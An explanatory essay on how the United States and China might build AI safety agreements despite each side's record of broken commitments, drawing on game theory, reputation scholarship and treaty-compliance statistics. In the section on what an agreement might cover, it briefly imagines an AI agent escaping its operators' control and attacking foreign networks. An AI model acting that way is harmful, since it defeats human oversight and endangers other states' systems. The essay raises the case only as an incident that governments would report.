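# Designing AI safety agreements between states with histories of broken commitments

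## What counts as a broken commitment, and why it matters for AI

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept limits on how they develop or use advanced AI, or agree to keep each other informed about it. The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, have no treaty limiting either country's AI. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

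The United States and China have reason to fear the same dangers from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two that cross borders: AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of highly capable systems. Yet neither government trusts the other to show restraint. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation groundless.

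A state that restrains its AI development alone can fall behind its rival and still suffer the harm it was trying to prevent. For example, if careless development of some AI system would help terrorists obtain a biological weapon, they would still get that help if one country took care and its rival did not. Baker and colleagues think fear of this outcome already shapes domestic law, because by 2025 lawmakers in both countries appeared to have backed away from stricter AI rules to avoid losing ground to the other.

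Each side also has complaints about the other's past conduct. Americans cite a 2015 promise by China's president, Xi Jinping, to stop the online theft of trade secrets. Chinese officials cite the American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. These complaints differ in kind because Americans allege that China secretly continued the theft, whereas the United States announced its withdrawals publicly.

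### What an AI agreement might cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers produce it in a training run, during which software processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Training requires specialised processors, usually called AI chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with ample power and cooling.

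An Nvidia H100, a chip in wide use since 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers starting at 10²⁵ training operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Treaty designers are interested in compute because ten thousand chips need a building and a power line, whereas code and know-how fit on a memory stick. Baker and colleagues therefore study only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, a limit that would leave most research at universities and small companies unaffected.

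A modest agreement would require each government to warn the other of serious incidents, such as an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control and was attacking foreign networks. A more demanding one would require each side to declare large training runs, including where they take place, how much compute they use, and perhaps what safety tests the developer has planned. An even stricter agreement would limit development. It might cap training compute, or require developers to measure how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk before they release it widely. Governments could also agree on which decisions their armed forces may leave to a machine.

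AI commitments differ in how much a state could gain by breaking them. A government that fails to report an incident gains some secrecy and perhaps avoids embarrassment. One that secretly trains a far larger model than its rival's may gain a lasting military or economic lead, so a history of broken commitments is a stronger argument against a cap on development than against a hotline.

### Six meanings of a broken commitment

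Diplomats and commentators use the phrase "broken commitment" for at least six situations.

| Kind | What the state does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret breach | Violates an obligation still in force and hides it | The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large covert germ-weapons programme |
| Open breach | Violates an obligation still in force, in plain view | In March 1935 Germany announced conscription, in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles |
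| Lawful withdrawal | Leaves on the terms that the agreement provides | The United States gave six months' notice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 |
| Suspension | Stops performing some or all of its obligations without leaving | In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States |
| Lapsed political pledge | Stops honouring a promise that had no legal force | American officials said by 2018 that China had gone back on the 2015 trade-secrets pledge; China denied it |
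| Dispute over meaning | Acts on a reading of the text that other parties reject | In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of space-based defences using new technology; the Soviet Union disagreed |

Strictly speaking, only secret and open violations are certain to count as breaches. A state that leaves with proper notice has not violated the agreement, because it used an exit its partners agreed to when they signed. They may still feel betrayed, and they may be wise to expect another departure.

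Suspension is harder to classify. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a two-party treaty may suspend or end it if the other party commits a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Whether a suspension is lawful can therefore depend on who broke the treaty first, which is usually what the parties dispute. When Russia suspended New START, it accused the United States of a material breach. The United States denied this and called the suspension legally invalid.

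Two governments can therefore classify the same episode differently. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it gave the required notice and said that Russia had secretly built a forbidden missile. Russia denied this, accused the United States of its own violations, and blamed it for ending the treaty. An American official could list the episode as a secret Russian breach followed by a lawful withdrawal, while a Russian official could list it as an American breach followed by a walkout.

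Some failures to comply involve no bad faith. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of research on why states keep treaties, Simmons (1998) notes that governments may sincerely try to comply and still fall short. The United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, but kept working until they finished, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Simmons adds that negotiators often word agreements to allow a range of readings, and that governments often behave ambiguously on purpose.

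One AI agreement is already loosely worded. After Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways in a single interview. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would cover a drone's choice of flight path, but the second probably would not. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so either could later accuse the other of breaking it, and both could be acting in good faith.

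How a state's past agreements failed affects what the next one needs. If the state cheated in secret, its partners will want inspections. If it tends to leave openly after an election, inspections won't help, and the more useful terms are those that set how much notice it must give and what it forfeits by leaving. If past disputes came from loose wording, the easiest fix is more precise wording.

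### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state does under a treaty and what it would have done without it. People who argue from a state's record often confuse the two.

Suppose a treaty caps any training run at 10²⁷ operations. Country A never planned a run above 10²⁶, so it complies, but the treaty has no effect on its conduct. Country B would have trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations but, because of the treaty, stops at 2 × 10²⁷. B is in breach, at twice the limit, but the treaty has still cut its largest run by 60 per cent. Judged by compliance alone, A is a success and B is a failure, even though the treaty changed only B's conduct.

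Treaty effects are also much harder to establish. An inspector can in principle measure what B did, but researchers can only estimate what B would have done without the treaty, for example by comparing members with similar countries that stayed out.

Simmons distinguishes compliance with a treaty from its effectiveness, since all the members of a badly designed pollution treaty might obey it while the air stayed as dirty as before. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI. Even if inspectors can prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, someone still has to show that models below that limit are safe enough. A compute cap that every party respected would achieve little if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

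Simmons explains that we cannot score a state's record on ordinary treaty rules by the share of promises it has kept, because nobody knows what to count in the total. A state that belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention complies with it on every day that it makes no such weapons, and it is unclear whether that should count as one kept promise or as thousands. Scholars looking at the same conduct have disagreed sharply about whether treaties govern most foreign policy or hardly affect it.

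### Why no outsider can enforce such an agreement

If a company breaks a contract, a court can rule against it and officials can seize its property to enforce the ruling. No comparable authority can enforce agreements between great powers. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has consented in general. If a state ignores a judgment, the other party can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

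The United States and China have both rejected international rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting armed rebels against Nicaragua's government. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the award void. Enforcement would remain difficult even without the veto, because no coalition would accept the losses involved in forcing a large nuclear-armed state to shut down a data centre.

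That leaves the parties to respond themselves. They can stop keeping their side of the bargain, withdraw benefits in another field, or refuse the next deal. They may even prefer weak enforcement. Simmons describes a model that the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke built to explain the mild penalties under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty. A government that signs a trade agreement cannot be sure which industries will demand protection in five years. It may one day need to break the rules, so it favours short, light punishments. Light punishments deter less, so the members also promise less. A government unsure how badly it will want a larger AI model in two years has a similar reason to resist harsh penalties.

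### Reputation and two doubts about it

Reputation is the most common explanation for why governments keep so many agreements even when, as with great powers, nobody can compel them to. A state's reputation is what others believe about its tendencies, judging by its past actions. Simmons traces the argument to the political scientist Robert Keohane, among others. In this account, a government resists the quick gain from cheating because it expects to lose more in the long run. Agreements help partly by making conduct more visible, so that a breach does more damage to a state's reputation.

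The argument holds only if several conditions are met. Other governments must learn of the breach and attribute it to something lasting about the state, not to one leader or emergency. For AI, they must usually also infer a state's reliability from its conduct on trade, climate or nuclear weapons, since neither the United States nor China has a record on AI treaties. They must then deny the offender something it wants, and the offender must have foreseen this and cared.

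States may mainly join treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school, which explains world politics by power and interest, conceded that states had "in most instances" scrupulously observed international law. Simmons recounts that he attributed this to shared interests or the balance of power and gave the law itself little credit. If that is right, a state with a clean record has chosen promises that were easy to keep, and its record is little guide to how it would treat a hard one. Raymond Aron, another realist, warned against judging international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems, and a limit on frontier AI would be neither routine nor secondary.

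The other doubt is whether governments will punish a breach when they learn of it. They may decide that the offender's trade, or its signature on the next treaty, matters more to them than punishing it as a warning to others. They may also blame a previous administration and deal with the new one. Washington and Beijing do negotiate despite their grievances. They announced the AI dialogue 18 days after the American agencies made their distillation charge.

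## Theory: when a state gains by keeping its word

No court can force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement, so each will keep it only while it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked out when a self-interested party would keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

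Suppose two states, A and B, agree to cap their training runs. Each year, each state either complies or defects by training above the cap. The table lists their payoffs, which measure how much each government values the result, with A's first.

| | B complies | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from cheating a partner who complies (5 here), R for the payoff when both comply (3), and P for the payoff when both cheat (1). A state that complies while the other cheats receives the lowest payoff, 0.

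If the two states face this choice only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner that complies, and 1 instead of 0 against one that defects. Both therefore defect and receive 1, although each would receive 3 if both complied.

Repetition can change the result, because a state that cheats this year may lose by it later. How much the later loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 due next year. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 now. An impatient government has a low δ, and so does one that doubts the arrangement will survive another year.

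Now suppose each state complies until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A state that always complies receives R every year, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P every year afterwards, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and rearranging gives the condition for keeping the agreement:

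δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. A government with δ of 0.9 values permanent compliance at 30 and cheating at 14, so it complies. A government with δ of 0.4 values permanent compliance at 5 and cheating at about 5.7, so it cheats. The threshold rises with the payoff from cheating. If cheating earned 21 instead of 5, only governments with δ of at least 0.9 would comply.

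An agreement that meets this condition for both states is self-enforcing. The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states that each expect the other to defect will both keep defecting. The condition assumes that the victim discovers the breach within a year. If detection is slow or unreliable, the cheater collects T for longer and the threshold rises.

### Punishments that end

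Governments rarely retaliate forever. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, could find few if any cases in which a state answered a violation by ending the treaty and refusing to make a similar one. Permanent retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Downs and Jones imagine oil producers that threaten to abandon their production limits for good if any member pumps too much. One member does, and the others carry out the threat. Later, the violator's president points out that their country has already lost more than it gained, and that everyone would profit from restoring the limits. The others have every reason to agree, so a member that foresees this won't believe the threat.

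Shorter punishments deter only more patient governments. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in each year of punishment. A single year of punishment never deters cheating, because a later loss counts for less than an immediate gain. Two years deter a government whose δ is at least 0.62, and three years deter one whose δ is at least 0.54.

Downs and Jones prefer to explain mild penalties by the burden of complying, which varies from year to year. Under the threat of permanent retaliation, a government with δ of 0.8 would comply while the temptation stayed at 5, but would cheat if an unforeseen event raised it above 11. Governments that expect such shocks may want mild penalties, as Downs and Rocke argued about postwar trade, so some breaches are normal even in a treaty that serves its members well. Tolerating breaches suits tariffs, because a few years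 of protection do limited harm, but it would suit an AI cap badly if a single breach could settle the competition.

### Retaliation and reputation

Downs and Jones use "retaliation" for the victim's response to a breach and for any punishment by the organisation that runs the treaty. They use "reputation" only for cases where states come to see the offender as less reliable and change how they deal with it in other agreements, now or later. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that concern for reputation, fear of retaliation and worry about setting precedents could lead self-interested governments to obey the rules "even when myopic self-interest counsels them not to".

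The legal scholar Andrew Guzman turned this idea into a theory of why states obey international law. Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that a state with a good record can make more credible promises, so others concede more in return for them. A state that breaks a promise loses some of that bargaining power. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, recounts that Guzman compared reputation to collateral in an earlier article, since a state puts it at risk whenever it signs an agreement. Guzman also explained why retaliation by the wider community is unreliable. Measures such as trade sanctions cost the countries that impose them, so each country would rather leave the job to others, whereas it loses nothing by lowering its opinion of an offender.

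Reputation could also deter cheating in the repeated game. If other countries responded to a breach by offering the cheater worse terms, and this reduced its yearly payoff after cheating from 1 to 0, the threshold for δ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Some governments that retaliation alone could not deter would then comply.

Penalties in an unrelated field may look like a loss of reputation without being one. Downs and Jones give the example of the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement with the UN on weapons inspections. The countries that imposed them wanted to force Iraq to change course, and were not predicting that it would break its other agreements too. Countries imposed sanctions on South Africa over apartheid for the same purpose, though they had no treaty to enforce. A government that doubts a partner's reliability cuts cooperation where it expects to suffer from the next breach,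 while one that wants to coerce a partner cuts it where the partner will suffer most.

Whether an agreement should publish inspectors' findings depends on who would respond to a violation. If third countries would trust an offender less, publication strengthens deterrence. If the United States and China fear only each other's response, publication adds little deterrence and might expose commercial or military secrets.

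### How a breach changes beliefs

In Guzman's model, a state's reputation changes only when it does something observers did not expect. Guzman notes that nobody would think better of Iceland for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Nor would anyone learn much if a country in civil war failed to send environmental inspectors into the fighting. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply unless it would lose more than some amount X by doing so. They expect a state with a bad reputation to give up at a smaller loss, Y.

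Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a breach might change observers' view of a state. Suppose observers put the chance that a state is reliable at 0.7. In hard times, when keeping a promise is difficult, reliable states breach with probability 0.3 and unreliable ones with probability 0.9. In easy times, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.5.

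Among 100 such states, 70 are reliable and 30 are unreliable. In hard times, 21 of the reliable states and 27 of the unreliable ones breach, so the probability that a breaching state is reliable is 21/48, or about 0.44, down from 0.7 before the breach. In easy times, an average of 1.4 reliable states and 15 unreliable ones breach, so the probability falls to about 0.09. Observers can use the same method to learn from compliance.

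| What the state does | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Revised chance that it is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches in hard times | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Breaches in easy times | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Complies in hard times | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Complies in easy times | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In this example, observers put the chance that the state is reliable at only 0.09 after its fall. If it then keeps two promises in hard times, they will again put that chance above 0.7, but in easy times it would need to keep five.

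Real observers would find this harder. An offender will usually claim that times were hard, and its rivals will disagree. An unreliable state may also behave well to win trust. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player keeps its word while little is at stake, then exploits the resulting trust once the stakes are high. If governments behave like this, years of punctual incident reports would be weak evidence that a state would respect a cap on training compute.

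### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones reject the assumption, built into this arithmetic, that reliability is a single trait that shows in everything a state does. If breaking one treaty damaged a state's reputation in every other area, they argue, states would comply more than they do, and each state would comply with all its treaties at about the same rate. In fact, a state's compliance varies widely between treaties, and its partners notice. When Downs and Jones were writing, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its share of NATO's costs. UN officials and European governments therefore judged its reliability as a payer differently, and each planned accordingly.

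Downs and Jones think a breach is evidence about another agreement only under two conditions. The same kinds of events must make both agreements burdensome to keep, and the offender must value the other agreement no more than the one it broke. They illustrate the second condition with an incident in Haiti, where a small local force turned back American troops arriving on a UN mission. An American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. But Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried about American protection, because Germans knew how much more the United States valued that commitment.

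The two conditions help show which of the complaints that Americans and Chinese make about each other are relevant to an AI agreement. How hard an AI cap is to keep would depend on technical surprises and military rivalry. The American departure from the ABM Treaty is therefore fairly good evidence, since the United States left to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Chinese theft of trade secrets, if it happened as alleged, is useful evidence for a similar reason, because it concerned a race for technology. The American withdrawal from the Paris agreement is weaker evidence, since it was driven largely by energy policy and domestic politics. Even the ABM case would be weak evidence if the United States came to value an AI agreement far more than it had valued that treaty.

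Downs and Jones add that a large state learns little when a partner breaks its word to a small one, since the partner probably values the large state more. On this reasoning, the American exit from the nuclear deal with Iran and China's rejection of the ruling in the South China Sea case brought by the Philippines are weak evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other. Smaller countries that might join an AI agreement have more reason to study both episodes.

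Guzman accepts that states may have different reputations in different fields but argues that reputation still matters. If only trade conduct affects a country's standing in trade, each trade decision affects that standing more than it would if conduct on climate and human rights also counted. Separate reputations therefore strengthen the incentive to comply in fields where a state wants future deals, and weaken it elsewhere. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, reports that in a later book Guzman compared the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest in the field where the breach occurs and weaker in more distant ones. Statistical work is needed to measure how far the effect spreads.

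Guzman's reply applies to an AI agreement only if both governments expect to want more AI agreements. A government puts little of its reputation at risk in a one-off agreement, but more in one that both sides regard as the first of many, even if the terms are modest.

### How much weight reputation carries

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubted that treaties can solve problems that need many countries to cooperate. By Guzman's account, they accepted that states care about reputation but gave several reasons not to expect much from it. A state has more than one reputation, as Downs and Jones had argued. Changing circumstances make some treaties obsolete. A state may care more about other kinds of reputation, some of which conflict with a reputation for obeying the law. And compliance varies from treaty to treaty, which is hard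 to explain if reputation drives it.

Guzman answers that these points show only that reputation is one influence among several. A state that ignores an obsolete treaty loses no standing, because nobody expects the treaty to bind. A government may want to look tough as well as law-abiding, but its wish to look law-abiding still has some influence. We should expect compliance to vary, because the other advantages and disadvantages of complying vary. Reputation will change the decision only where those other considerations are nearly balanced.

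This defence succeeds, but Guzman himself expects other interests to overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. Blandford quotes an earlier article in which Guzman concluded that arms agreements, among other subjects, were "unlikely to be affected by international law". Downs and Jones, by contrast, expected reputation to help most in trade and security, because the shocks that upset those agreements also upset many others. The two views are compatible, because a security breach may damage a state's reputation more than any other kind of breach and still not damage it enough to outweigh what the state hopes to gain.

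Blandford argues that Guzman counts too few of the consequences of breaking a commitment. Guzman looks mainly at the worse terms an offender will get in later treaties. When a state breaks a security commitment, its rivals may also build up their forces and form alliances against it, and others may refuse it informal help, such as the use of bases or airspace. A treaty defines violations in advance, so other countries can see when one has occurred and more easily agree on a response. For AI, Blandford's argument is a reason to prefer rules that outsiders can understand, such as a numerical threshold for training compute, to a promise to act responsibly.

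Goldsmith and Posner's doubts apply mainly to treaties with many members. Guzman notes that they relied on reputation and retaliation to explain cooperation between two states. Their objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a US–China agreement, but it applies fully to a worldwide AI treaty. Brewster raises another problem that a worldwide treaty would share with agreements on climate change and nuclear proliferation. If the goal needs nearly everyone to take part, shutting an offender out of future agreements harms the remaining members, who may do better to offer it help or easier terms.

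### When governments change

Brewster objects to models in which "the state" weighs its own long-term reputation, because the people who decide whether to keep a treaty may expect to leave office in two years. The δ that matters in the repeated game is the current government's, and it may be high after an election victory and low before an expected defeat. Political parties outlast their leaders, but they too must win the next election. A dictator who feels secure may plan decades ahead, while one who faces a revolt may think only of the coming weeks.

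Changes of government also affect what observers learn. Brewster's example is the George W. Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the American reputation for obeying international law. If foreigners blamed that administration's own policies, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed voters' preferences, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom that the American constitution gives any president in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint. In that case, Brewster points out, a bad reputation would do little to discourage breaches, because a president who can hardly improve the country's reputation has little reason to protect it.

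A change of government may also make a state less reliable on one subject and more reliable on another. Brewster imagines a Green party that wins power, keeps environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did, and breaks a trade agreement that limits environmental rules. Observers would be wrong to conclude from that breach that the country had become generally untrustworthy.

According to Blandford, Guzman said in 2002 that whether a new government escapes its predecessor's reputation depends on the circumstances. Blandford adds that in several states that Western governments find threatening, including China, the real decision-makers had long been much the same. So China's record under Xi is a better guide to what he would do than one American president's record is to what the next would do, though this does not make Xi more trustworthy. A Chinese negotiator may worry most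 about the next American election, and an American negotiator about what China's current leaders are hiding.

Brewster's most damaging criticism is that the theory is hard to test. In 2002 the Bush administration imposed steel tariffs that violated world trade rules. Brewster argues that a scholar using Guzman's theory could say this badly damaged the American reputation in every field, or that it damaged only the administration's reputation for keeping trade rules on politically sensitive goods such as steel. The example with Bayes' rule has the same weakness. The probability falls to 0.44 or to 0.09 depending on whether times were hard, and an analyst who decides whether they were hard after seeing how other countries reacted can explain any reaction. A later review of books on the subject, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, found scholars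 moving towards agreement that reputation matters and a clearer account of when it matters most.

### If a lead could be permanent

The prospect of retaliation or a damaged reputation deters a state from cheating because either would leave it worse off later. This deterrent fails if cheating could give the state so large a lead in AI that nobody could make it worse off.

Let w be the probability that cheating for one year produces a permanent lead, which then pays the cheater 5 every year whatever the rival does. If the attempt fails, the rival retaliates as before and the cheater receives 1 a year. The cheater's expected yearly payoff afterwards is 5w + (1−w), or 1 + 4w, which replaces P in the condition for keeping the agreement. The threshold for δ is 0.5 when w is 0, 0.67 when w is 0.25, and 0.83 when w is 0.4. Once w reaches 0.5, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain the agreement.

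Above that point, patience strengthens the incentive to cheat, because a government that cares more about the distant future also puts a higher value on dominating it. A secure leadership that plans for decades would be the best partner in an ordinary repeated game, but here it has the strongest reason to cheat. It would not fear for its reputation either. In Guzman's account, states protect their reputations because they expect to need partners, and a dominant state might need few. The hostile alliances that Blandford describes would have to form before the state's lead became secure.

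Cooperation can fail even before anyone is close to such a lead. If both governments were certain that 2030 would be the last year in which either could respond to the other, neither would have a reason to comply that year, since no punishment could follow. Expecting the agreement to fail in 2030 anyway, neither would have a reason to comply in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Cooperation can survive if the end date is uncertain. If each year had a one in five chance of being the last, a government with a δ of 0.9 would act as if its δ were 0.72, which is still above the threshold of 0.5.

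A permanent lead also raises the trust a government needs before it signs. Suppose a government with δ of 0.9 intends to comply, and its partner will either comply for good or cheat in the first year. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 30 to the government, and no agreement is worth 10. If it can retaliate after being cheated, being cheated is worth 9, so it should sign if it sees even a 5 per cent chance that the partner will comply. If being cheated means permanent defeat, worth 0, it should sign only if that chance is at least one in three.

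Suppose, in the earlier example, that keeping an AI cap would be a hard-times promise. The state that had breached in hard times would then keep the cap with a probability of about 0.36, and the state that had breached in easy times with about 0.15. Signing with either would be worthwhile if the victim of cheating could recover. If the victim could not recover, signing would be barely worthwhile with the first state and not worthwhile with the second.

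This is a strong argument for refusing to sign, but it holds only if having no agreement is tolerable. A government that expected to lose an open race might value no agreement at 5 instead of 10, and one chance in six would then be enough to justify signing. A government that expected to win would demand better odds, but a lead that looks decisive can be brief. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949.

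The value of w also depends on what an agreement covers and how soon the other side would learn of a breach. It would be close to zero for a failure to report an AI incident, which ordinary retaliation could still deter. It could be high for a secret training run far above a cap, but detecting the run before it finished would lower w, because the rival could respond before the new model was ready.

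## Statistics on who joins treaties and who keeps them

Governments keep most of their treaties most of the time. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes built an influential theory on this finding in the early 1990s. In their view, governments seldom break treaties on purpose to gain an advantage, and usually fall short because the wording is vague, they lack money or expertise, or their economy or society has changed in ways they cannot control. Punishment does little about these causes, so Chayes and Chayes wanted treaty members to settle disputes by discussion, help those that struggle to comply, and make everyone's conduct easier to see.

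If they were right, negotiators could write an AI agreement without threats and be somewhat reassured by the many treaties that the United States and China have kept. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but replied that most treaties might require states to do very little.

### Easy promises

Governments choose which commitments to take on, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. To show how this can make compliance statistics misleading, Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching did harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she decides that rehearsals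 are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras now choose easier music.

To compare treaties fairly, researchers would need to know their depth, meaning how far each requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two patient countries (with a discount factor, δ, of 0.95) would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts those tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A treaty without penalties may therefore have an excellent compliance record only because its members never attempted anything harder.

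Some nuclear arms control agreements fit this account. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could honour these terms and still carry out most of their plans. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, since most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it.

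Later arms treaties are harder to explain this way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the START agreements cut the warheads they covered by about 40 per cent, yet none provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This argument is more convincing for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

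Trade supports their argument better, because its rules and their enforcement grew stricter together over several decades. Under the postwar trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When members agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), they removed the veto, so a ruling stood unless every member opposed it.

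None of this proves that any particular treaty is shallow. Other researchers looked for a treaty that only some countries had signed, so that they could estimate what governments would have done without it.

### The dispute over Article VIII

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and monitors its members' economic policies. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for current transactions. An importer, for example, must be free to buy dollars to pay a foreign supplier. Governments are tempted to block such payments when their reserves run low. Members may accept the obligation whenever they choose but cannot formally withdraw their acceptance.

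The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting the article or punish them for staying out, so the article is a good place to look for the influence of reputation. In 2000 Simmons compared signatories with governments that had stayed out. After allowing for measurable differences such as economic growth, foreign reserves and swings in import and export prices, she found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She credited reputation, arguing that investors and traders expect a signatory to keep payments free and that a government loses credibility if it disappoints them.

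*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyses the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Each observation is one country in one year. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent) for non-signatories.

The gap of 50 points is weak evidence of a large treaty effect, because many signatories changed their policies before they signed. The share of them that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. By then they were behaving much like countries that had already signed. IMF officials had encouraged this order by first pressing governments to remove their restrictions and usually urging them to accept Article VIII only afterwards.

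Von Stein found it unlikely that governments reformed early to gain a good reputation by the time they signed. Countries restricted payments least in the year they signed and somewhat more often later, which would be odd for a government trying to impress investors. Even long before signing, countries that would eventually sign restricted payments less than those that never did, so the two groups seem to have differed from the start.

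### Correcting for what nobody measured

Medical researchers face the same problem if they let patients decide whether to take a drug. Only the sick will take it, so comparing them with the healthy confuses the drug's effect with the reasons for taking it. Researchers solve this by assigning the drug at random, which nobody can do with treaties.

Simmons had adjusted for differences that she could measure, but von Stein worried about unmeasured ones, such as how firmly a country's leaders believed in open markets. Leaders with that belief would be more likely to sign the treaty and less likely to restrict payments, even if the treaty had no influence on them.

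Von Stein estimated three equations together. One predicts which countries sign, another which signatories restrict payments, and the third which non-signatories do. Some countries sign although their growth and reserves suggest that they would not. If those countries also restrict payments less than their circumstances suggest, some unmeasured trait probably explains both. Von Stein found this pattern among signatories, where the correlation between unexplained signing and unexplained restrictions was about −0.53. Among non-signatories it was about −0.34, which was too uncertain to rule out chance.

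She then calculated an average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments under two equations, one for non-signatories and one for signatories, while holding its unmeasured traits fixed. The difference is her estimate of the treaty's effect. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, having signed made it 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments again. From the second year on, the effect almost disappeared.

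Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that do not intend to comply. Qualifying takes effort and political capital, so those governments rarely try. Investors can therefore learn something from a signature even if the legal promise has little effect afterwards. She still considered the IMF useful, because its officials promoted the reforms that let countries qualify and kept out those that had not made them.

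### Screening and constraining together

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same journal issue with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreeing that countries do not sign at random. They argued that if breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it should make it, so a treaty that constrains its members will also screen them. A government may sign in good faith, face an unforeseen temptation, and resist because breaking the treaty would damage its reputation. Simmons and Hopkins also thought that reforms governments make to prepare for signing should count as part of the treaty's effect.

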